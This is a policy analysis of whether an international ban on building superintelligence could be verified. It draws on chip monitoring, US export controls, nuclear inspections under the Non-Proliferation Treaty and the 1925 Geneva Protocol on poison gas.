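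Small experiments are not enough, however. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so a laboratory has to run larger tests to find out which are worth using. It also needs researchers who know what to try. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough for inspectors to interview many. Inspectors would lose some of this advantage if AI systems took over the research, since a secret project could then proceed with only chips and a copy of a capable model.

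A cheat could also do forbidden work in a known data centre. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model, so counting them does not show how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. They could also monitor each chip's power consumption, though a well-funded state might learn to defeat this monitoring.

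Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could still run an existing model for users, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run.

If every subtler method failed, inspectors could switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, which makes known chips a much smaller worry than hidden ones. But a government would have to give up useful services to prove it was complying, and a ban that allowed existing AI products would lose much of its appeal if inspectors had to do this repeatedly.

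Scher also suggests making secret research less useful by having inspectors review the code for every training run on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A hidden laboratory might still discover something important, but it could not use the discovery in a large permitted data centre without showing it to the inspectors.

### What inspectors could do now

Physical inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Chips that securely report their location were at least two years away when their report appeared in November 2024. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop, plus another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Most of the methods in the report needed years of research,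 and in 2026 Scher still said that verifying how chips are used needed significant development.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research. Intelligence gathering, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers are ready to use, and he expects intelligence and whistleblowers to be the best ways of finding covert projects. It would also be easy to make several employees of each laboratory sign statements that no forbidden work was under way, but he thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. For surprise searches, he points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, though no member has ever done so.

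Some detection methods keep working when clusters are small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes among these whistleblowing and chain-of-custody checks, which track each chip from one holder to the next. Inspectors could also examine suppliers' records, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. They could compare buildings with their plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

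Nearly all of this requires the host government's consent, which the American and British bills cannot secure in China. Washington and London might have clear photographs of a Chinese data centre without knowing what was running inside. "Unverifiable" therefore describes a national ban, as a check on foreign rivals, much better than it describes MIRI's treaty. Under the treaty, inspectors would probably find a project at the scale of today's frontier but would probably miss a small one.

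Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements on AI, even if they had to do so very soon. But they assume worldwide political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a stronger claim, describing MIRI's plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. In his 2026 paper on research restrictions, where small experiments matter most, Scher says he is still unsure how easy verification would be.

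Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote all three works while at MIRI, so their agreement that verification is worth attempting is not independent confirmation. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, are more pessimistic about hidden chips. They say nobody could rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively concealed it. For known chips and new production, however, they mostly accept published verification designs as sufficient without testing them.

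### When leaders suspect a covert project

MIRI admits that its treaty could force leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

As in Katzke and Futerman's example, whether to keep the agreement depends on which danger looks greater. Suppose a president suspects a secret project, gives it a 10% chance of success, and thinks its success would be a catastrophe. She should keep the agreement if she thinks a renewed race would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe, and abandon it if she thinks that chance is only 5%.

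Uncertainty about existing chips would add to the suspicion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. This is one reason MIRI wants intelligence agencies to search for chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations. MIRI's proposed treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. By the calculation used for the table, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit on a training run.

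In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project estimates, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the American government does its job competently. The project's members disagreed about the modelling and remain substantially uncertain.

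Those small percentages amount to many chips because the scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. The median estimate for the secret project was about 1.5 million, before adjusting for the chance of discovery. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in under three weeks. MIRI similarly argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

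The AI Futures Project replies that a secret project would still be slow, because it would have far less computing power than an ordinary frontier project of the time. This is plausible if progress depends mainly on computing power, but less reassuring if the secret project finds a much better algorithm.

### Why a ban gets harder to check

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. MIRI's treaty paper uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. At that rate, a dangerous project that needs 100,000 H100s today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, when satellites will be of little use.

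The rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing power a project needs is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year, and in January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about four. A project that needs 100,000 chips would need only 10,000 after nearly four years at the slowest of these rates, or after about 17 months at the fastest.

Algorithmic progress may also be less useful to small projects than these averages imply. Scher cites 2025 work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A participant in the forum discussion of *AI 2040* claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a cheat with 1,000 chips would gain much less from recent discoveries than a company with 100,000. But progress can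 come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the estimate MIRI uses.

These rates describe a field in which thousands of people work openly, and a ban would change that. Scher guesses informally that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold annual improvement would fall to between 1% and 12% a year, and the necessary cluster would take 21 to 210 years to shrink from 100,000 chips to 10,000. With the diminishing returns that Gan assumes for research computing, it would take roughly 7 to 21 years.

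Although those dates are not forecasts, they show how law and stigma could help verification even if they don't lead to anyone being caught. If fewer people improve the algorithms, inspectors can rely on looking for large buildings for longer. A ban that limited chips but allowed research would lose this benefit, and might leave inspectors trying to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that inspectors could do this, and says it would be morally undesirable anyway. It therefore wants to restrict research, although it acknowledges that doing so is normally a bad idea.

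The AI Futures Project also wants to hold back algorithms, but its plan lets the number of chips grow. It argues that methods, unlike chips, leak to covert projects, so the open field can advance more safely by using more chips. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this would pile up "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect the extra chips to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed.

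One critic of the plan proposed that American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories while governments stop researchers from publishing their algorithms. Another participant asked what would happen if one of those laboratories discovered a way to build superintelligence on very few chips. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it without the other finding out. The agreement would survive only if each government feared losing control too much to build, even though its rival might already be building. The critic conceded that this would be very bad, but preferred it to publishing the method.

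### American chip controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has repeatedly changed which chips the rules cover. These controls are a useful test of a ban that cannot be fully enforced, because AI developers badly want the chips and the government cannot track every shipment.

Export controls on chips certainly leak. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) describes the diversion of chips to China, increasingly through third countries. In 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore charged people in connection with shipments of restricted chips or the servers that contain them. Such cases prove that the trade exists but are a poor guide to its size, since they leave out smugglers who weren't caught. Some of the million or so chips without a known owner may have reached China, but ownership records alone can't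 show whether they did.

Chinese companies can use chips that never enter China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American export rules, Jimmy Goodrich described companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, getting access to huge clusters in other countries. Customs officers cannot stop an engineer in Beijing from logging in to a data centre abroad. This displacement is fairly mild, because the chips stay where American officials can find them, but it shows that controlling where a chip goes does not control who uses it.

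The export controls still seem to have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. CSIS judged that China faced persistent shortages of computing power even after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. In the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips, or less than 6%. That count leaves out any chips Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody knows how many chips these companies would have bought without the controls.

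But Chinese companies lagged less in capability than in chips. In November 2025, three years after the controls began, MIRI's treaty paper estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused. Chinese developers had learned to do more with fewer chips, and they could still read published research and study foreign products.

Supporters of a superintelligence ban can point out that export controls, despite many loopholes, made AI chips scarce for Chinese companies even though a powerful government wanted them to have the chips. Critics can point out that those companies still stayed close behind the leading developers. A full ban would also stop the published research and new products from which the Chinese companies learned. A treaty would add the Chinese government's promise to help stop smuggling, but if that government were running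 the covert project, it would be the main buyer of smuggled chips.

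## Nuclear programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty before 1997

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promised never to make or acquire any. For the treaty's first two decades, its inspectors could easily miss a member that broke this promise, so the period is a useful test of a ban that is hard to verify.

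Iraq, North Korea, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan all did secret nuclear work while the treaty bound them. The programmes of India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa are better known but did not violate the treaty. The first three countries never joined, and South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling the six bombs it had built. These four programmes are evidence of how fast a secret project can go, but not of how a ban fails.

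### What inspectors could see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that treaty members without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to acquire them. In 1972 it published a model agreement for these checks, INFCIRC/153. Each state declared its nuclear material and where it was held, and inspectors measured the material and compared it with the state's accounts. This method could catch a government that took plutonium from a declared store, but it was nearly useless for detecting an undeclared one.

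The agreement gave inspectors more authority than they used. It covered all of a state's nuclear material, and its negotiators had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to what the state reported. The agency could also request a special inspection elsewhere. In practice, inspectors kept to agreed points inside declared buildings. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* criticises even some recent inspectors for publicly describing this habit as a legal limit.

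Many governments preferred that the IAEA not search for undeclared nuclear material. According to an IAEA (1997) history, some members did not want the agency going on "fishing expeditions." Jacques Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, offers a more innocent explanation in *Timeline Iraq* (2004), which is that governments assumed countries would keep their promise not to build the bomb.

### Iraq before the Osirak strike

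Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and was considering nuclear weapons by 1971, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to that purpose. France went ahead with the sale even though Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb.

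Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). The Iraqis expected about 2. Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for a first bomb would have taken between 8 months and 5 years if nobody had been monitoring the reactor.

But French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and IAEA inspectors would have visited as often as every two weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used so much fuel that France would have noticed and could have cut off the supply. Reiter concludes that inspectors would probably have detected this. A former IAEA official argued at the time that Iraq could evade them. Iraq had also kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid.

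Israel did not wait to find out. On 7 June 1981 eight of its F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had started operating.

### The secret programme

Historians disagree about whether Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor interrupted a weapons programme or started one. Reiter says that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. In both accounts, Iraq worked much harder on a bomb after the strike. In August 1981, within weeks of the strike, a US State Department intelligence assessment warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in the bomb (quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear*, 2021).

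Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison to work on Iraq's nuclear programme, which he later ran. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, according to Reiter. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories.

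The programme tried several ways of getting material for a bomb:

- **Calutrons.** These machines use large magnets to bend beams of uranium ions. The lighter kind of uranium, which a bomb needs, bends more sharply and can be collected separately. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them. Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya and planned a duplicate.
- **Centrifuges.** These separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning them as a gas. With West German technology, Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and plans for 1,000.
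- **Plutonium.** Iraq secretly extracted about five grams from material irradiated in its Soviet-built reactor, which the IAEA was inspecting. It also started designing a hidden reactor but dropped the project in 1988 because, as the IAEA later learned, the calutrons had priority.
- **Reactor fuel.** After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched French and Soviet fuel that inspectors had been counting.

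The last case shows that accounting for dangerous material does not stop a government from seizing it. Technical problems, rather than inspectors, delayed the crash programme.

Nobody seems to know what the whole effort cost. Reiter says that after the strike the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the spending at roughly $1 billion over nearly a decade. Some of Reiter's information comes from former Iraqi scientists. Several colleagues and inspectors accused one of these scientists of exaggerating, so the $10 billion figure may be too high.

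Iraq's spending had produced little by 1991. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, according to reports collected in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Iraqi scientists had also not solved several bomb design problems, including how to shape the explosives that compress the core. Jafar had expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, thought Iraq could have had enough for two by 1995.

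Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq as "on the threshold" of a nuclear weapons capability, despite the programme's gross inefficiency. Hymans calls the programme a failure and thinks Saddam had more or less given up on his scientists before he invaded Kuwait. Iraq had only one working centrifuge, so "on the threshold" overstates how close it was. Still, inspectors had done nothing to slow the programme, and without the war Iraq could have continued it for years.

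Iraq moved its nuclear work into secrecy mainly because of an air strike on Osirak, a closely watched reactor, though the case is often cited as proof that bans drive work underground. Reiter concedes that effective inspections there might eventually have encouraged Iraq to build something in secret, but he thinks the strike probably made that happen sooner.

### How inspectors found it

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the facilities they saw occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Baute says much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings on the same site.

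After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear facilities and open them to inspection. Iraq first denied having any weapon-usable material. The first inspection team arrived in May and found that Iraqi workers had stripped buildings of equipment and scattered debris to hide what they had been doing there. At Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for the transformer factory Iraq claimed to have there.

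Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets, just after the team had left. New intelligence suggested that Iraq had been using calutrons, and veterans of the American wartime programme studied photographs of the Tarmiya buildings.

The second team traced the magnets to a military camp, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. When the inspectors got in three days later, the magnets were gone. The team found the magnets again at another camp and arrived without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

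On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. In September another team seized documents about bomb design from offices in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in the car park for days, trying to get the papers back.

Iraq still withheld a good deal of information until August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country. The government feared he would reveal what was in its documents on centrifuges and bomb design, so it hurriedly released them first.

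Satellites, surprise visits, seized documents and insiders all helped the inspectors in Iraq, and supporters of a verified AI treaty hope to use similar methods. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors had far more authority there than any undefeated great power is likely to accept.

Missing the programme also had a later consequence. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. Hymans argues that American officials kept worrying that Iraq was again hiding something big, and that this fear was a key reason for the 2003 invasion. Yet on 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections, the IAEA had told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and their own investigators found no such programme either. The fear of hidden cheating, which can wreck an agreement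 in an assurance game, helped to cause a war even though inspectors had returned to Iraq and reached the correct conclusion.

### The reform of 1997

The IAEA began to change its methods soon after the discoveries in Iraq. Its governing board confirmed in the early 1990s that inspectors had to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the particles they collected for traces of enrichment.

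Other changes needed new legal powers. In May 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires participating states to give much fuller information about their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places. Baute thinks inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. But the protocol is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has a reason not to join. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 138 states had put it into effect by December 2021.

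### North Korea, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from the site and found that North Korea had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency's board demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal a few months later.

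Verification had worked well, since inspectors caught North Korea's lie within months of their first visit. Enforcement was much less successful. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. That test largely failed, but a second test in 2009 was more successful.

Libya joined the treaty in 1975, about five years after its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, began seeking a bomb. It could not make the equipment it needed, so it tried to buy it. In the late 1990s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who ran a smuggling network, agreed to supply a complete kit for a centrifuge plant, and later added drawings of a bomb. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi gave up the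 programme that December. According to Hymans, inspectors who came to collect the equipment found much of it still in packing crates.

South Korea began its bomb project around 1970 and joined the treaty in 1975. It ended the project later that decade, after the United States pressed it to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Some laboratory work continued in secret. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000. Inspectors had already found unexplained traces of plutonium in samples from the 1990s. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, and the government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

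Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 and accepted its obligations even after losing its seat at the United Nations. Its military research institute had a Canadian-supplied reactor well suited to making plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States made Taiwan stop work on extracting plutonium from the spent fuel, but Taiwan resumed the effort in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with details of the programme. The United States then forced Taiwan to shut the reactor. As far as outsiders know, Taiwan never assembled a bomb.

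In a smaller case, Romania's communist government secretly processed a little plutonium in 1985, and its successor reported the breach in 1992. Of all these violations, routine inspection clearly exposed only North Korea's. The others came to light through war, spies, a voluntary declaration or a change of government, which suggests that other small violations may have gone undiscovered.

### What secrecy cost

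If secret work under a ban is slow, a ban can be useful even when inspections are poor. The nuclear record seems to support this.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those took about 17 years on average. North Korea raises that average because its project took 29 years to reach the 2009 test. The other two averaged about 11 years.

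The later projects look different once treaty members are separated from the rest:

| Projects begun since 1970 | Got the bomb | Did not | Unresolved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the treaty | Pakistan, South Africa | Brazil | None |
| Inside it for at least part of the project | North Korea | Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria, Yugoslavia | Iran |

Of the seven projects inside the treaty, only North Korea's produced a bomb, and North Korea had left the treaty by the time it tested one. That is encouraging for supporters of imperfect bans, but ten cases cannot show that the treaty caused the difference, and statistical comparisons of many more countries also have problems. Hymans also warns that all lists of past projects are unreliable.

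Hymans himself mainly credits bad management. He argues that scientists build bombs efficiently when their leaders respect their professional judgement. Dictators in states with weak institutions tend to interfere, reward flattery and set colleagues against one another. Iraq's scientists started out enthusiastic, but years of being distrusted wore them down. Good management overcame poverty and isolation in China, where the general in charge protected his experts from political interference and they tested a bomb in nine years. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* similarly blames weak institutions, which left both dictators unable to tell how badly their programmes were doing.

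Hymans doubts that the treaty caused nuclear projects to slow down, because they had been slowing since the 1970s and its inspections were weak until the early 1990s. This is a good argument against crediting the inspectors, but a weaker one against crediting the treaty as a whole, which also gave suppliers a reason to refuse sales. France would not sell Iraq the reactor it wanted, and Hymans lists dependence on unreliable foreign suppliers among the programme's problems. But inspectors who later traced Iraq's purchases judged its secret buying network highly successful.

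Secrecy probably made the mismanagement worse, since outside experts could not tell Saddam that his project was failing. But secrecy does not always slow a project much. South Africa built its bombs in secret, and Hymans considers its project the only truly efficient one begun after 1970. Israel also built its arsenal in secret. Neither country was breaking the treaty, but both hid their work from hostile or disapproving governments. Both also had capable scientists and functioning institutions.

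### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that AI inspectors would lack. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and impossible to copy. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but companies use millions of them for ordinary business, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it. Even with these advantages, nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's programme for a decade. Their worst mistake was that they hardly looked for undeclared sites, and an AI treaty that required such searches from the start would avoid it.

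The likely cheats would also differ from Iraq and Libya, which were badly run states trying to master technology that others had developed decades earlier. The countries best placed to build superintelligence secretly are the United States and China, which have many of the world's best AI researchers and a record of completing very large technical projects. If Hymans is right about management, their secret projects would resemble the Manhattan Project more than Saddam's nuclear programme.

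South Korea and Taiwan are closer comparisons, since both had competent engineers and a serious reason to want the bomb. Both stopped under pressure from the United States, on which they depended for their defence. No country has similar leverage over the United States or China. Both superpowers also supported the nuclear treaty, which let them keep their own weapons while stopping others from getting any. A superintelligence ban would require the leading powers to give up something they want.

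A superintelligence ban without exceptions would at least be fairer than the treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. After the Osirak strike, Saddam complained to Jafar that Israel could have nuclear weapons and Iraq could not, and many governments that kept their promises have resented the exception for the five. But that exception also made late detection less dangerous. If Iraq had had a bomb in 1995, America's thousands of nuclear weapons would have given Saddam good reason not to use it. If a covert project built a controllable superintelligence while everyone else obeyed a ban, no other government would have one to deter it with.

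## Chemical weapons under the 1925 Geneva Protocol

Under Saddam Hussein, Iraq used poison gas against Iran for years, even though it had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of such weapons but had no inspectors. The Protocol was also in force during the Second World War, when the armies fighting in Europe had huge stocks of gas and almost never used them. Both supporters and critics of unverifiable bans therefore have to explain a case that seems to contradict their view.

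### A ban on use and nothing else

The Protocol took effect in 1928 and is about a page long. In NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, members accept a ban on using poison gas in war and extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". The Protocol does not restrict research, manufacture or stockpiling, and it provides for no inspections or penalties.

Even the ban on use had large gaps, because it bound members only "as between themselves". *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that this made it a kind of contract. A member could still use gas against a country that had not joined, a colony or a rebel group, and could retaliate against a member that used gas first. Many governments spelled out similar conditions in formal reservations. For them, the Protocol was only a promise not to use gas first, and they had good reason to keep stocks in case another country did. Most have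 since withdrawn their reservations.

Diplomats settled for banning the use of chemical weapons after deciding that going further was hopeless. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations argued that limiting production in peacetime would not keep gas out of a war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Experts at a conference in Washington reached much the same conclusion in 1922, partly because industry had peaceful uses for several of the gases. When the United States proposed an export ban at Geneva in 1925, other delegates objected that it would leave countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of those that had one.

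Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, wanted scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas so that nobody could gain from secrecy, but the League's advisers could not think of a way to persuade scientists to do this. According to Zanders, a 1924 League report warned that a hostile country with a large chemical industry could research new gases secretly, make them in its ordinary factories and launch a surprise attack.

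In the late 1930s, German chemists looking for insecticides discovered tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. Germany went on to make about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. The Protocol permitted all of this as long as nobody used the weapons. People now fear something similar from a covert AI project.

### Four wars in which governments used gas

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in the autumn of 1935, as Italian troops were invading. From that December, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Historians think Italy used several hundred tonnes, and a Soviet estimate put gas casualties at 15,000. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in June 1936. The League had already imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion that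 did not cover oil. It added none for the gas attacks, and it lifted the existing sanctions in July.

In 1937 Japan invaded China, which was a party to the Protocol. Japan was not, because it had signed but did not ratify until 1970. Chinese estimates run to about 2,000 Japanese gas attacks and 10,000 deaths. The League condemned Japan's use of gas in 1938, and President Roosevelt threatened retaliation in 1942.

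In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) reports that by 1942 the British had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The army thought it best to ignore the evidence, because a British response might lead to gas attacks on India. The chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

Egypt, a party to the Protocol since 1928, used gas in Yemen's civil war between 1963 and 1967, mostly on villages in areas held by royalist forces. The gas probably killed about 1,500 people. The Protocol arguably did not apply, since Yemen had not joined and the royalists were one side in a civil war. Egypt denied using gas. The Red Cross found strong evidence of it in 1967, but the United Nations never investigated.

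Iraq and Iran had both joined the Protocol long before Iraq began using mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s. Estimates of Iranian gas casualties range from about 50,000 to 100,000. Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish citizens, killing up to 5,000 people in Halabja in March 1988. UN experts confirmed the use of gas against Iran in 1984, and in 1986 the Security Council issued a statement blaming Iraq. Zanders says the Protocol provided the legal basis in 1987 for a permanent UN procedure to investigate such allegations. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for using gas, and the United States continued to give it military intelligence.

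Outsiders learned about the gas attacks during all four wars. Better verification would have settled some factual disputes, but the attackers escaped serious punishment mainly because no powerful government was willing to impose it. The British response to Japan is also a warning for anyone designing an AI treaty, because a government with good evidence of a violation may pretend not to have it.

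### Why armies in Europe held back

During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States each had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. None of them used gas on a large scale in battle, though Germany murdered more than two million people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers. Scholars have offered three main explanations for the restraint in battle, and each fits at least one case poorly.

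| Explanation | When an army should be most likely to use gas | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | The enemy has little or no gas | The United States did not gas Japanese troops in 1945 |
| Military dislike of gas | Its officers value gas and have prepared to use it | American commanders considered using gas in 1945, but the United States did not |
| Taboo | It does not think the ban protects this enemy | Governments bombed cities despite similar public condemnation |

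The four wars fit well with the theory that fear of retaliation deters gas attacks, because none of the victims could reply with gas on a comparable scale when the attacks began. The Allies' stated policy fits too. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, concludes that the trigger for Allied gas use was always going to be enemy gas use. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II*, says that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces, along with a shortage of raw materials and the early success of ordinary weapons.

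Some of the fear was mistaken. The chemist Otto Ambros later said he told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make tabun too. In fact, they had no nerve agents ready for use.

But retaliation cannot be the whole explanation. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* lists wars in which an army did not use gas even though its enemy could not have retaliated with it, including the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The best example is the American campaign in the Pacific, where gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Two of the other cases are less clear-cut, since American forces used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam and the United States accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan.

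It is also hard to explain the absence of gas attacks by fear of retaliation alone, because that fear did not prevent the bombing of cities. In August 1940 twelve German aircraft bombed London by mistake, killing four people. Churchill responded by sending about 100 bombers to Berlin, even though Germany could bomb London again.

#### Officers who disliked gas

In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that the armed forces' own habits and beliefs explain the difference, rather than the balance of power or international norms. British army officers disliked gas because it had complicated the battlefields of the First World War and brought civilian chemists into their affairs. The army put artillerymen in charge of developing it, who seemed more interested in their horses than in gas. German generals wanted to advance quickly, and gas would have slowed their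 troops and clogged their supply lines. The Royal Air Force was more open to gas, but not if it meant carrying fewer explosives and incendiaries.

Legro tests this by looking at how each side responded to accidents and provocations. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. German commanders assumed the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 twelve German soldiers in the Soviet Union had mustard-gas wounds, and their commanders let the matter drop.

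The Allies were just as anxious to avoid a gas war. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. According to Legro, about 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. Allied commanders imposed strict censorship and did not use the disaster as an excuse to retaliate.

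By contrast, Britain escalated its bombing after the raid on London. Churchill had reason to suspect that the raid was an accident, but the RAF had believed for years that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war. Legro compares seven cases involving submarines, bombing and gas, and explains escalation by what each military service believed. His explanation correctly predicts whether an incident led to escalation in all seven cases, while none of the three rival explanations gets more than three right. But he inferred those beliefs from the same history he was trying to explain, and he did not include a taboo among the rival explanations he scored.

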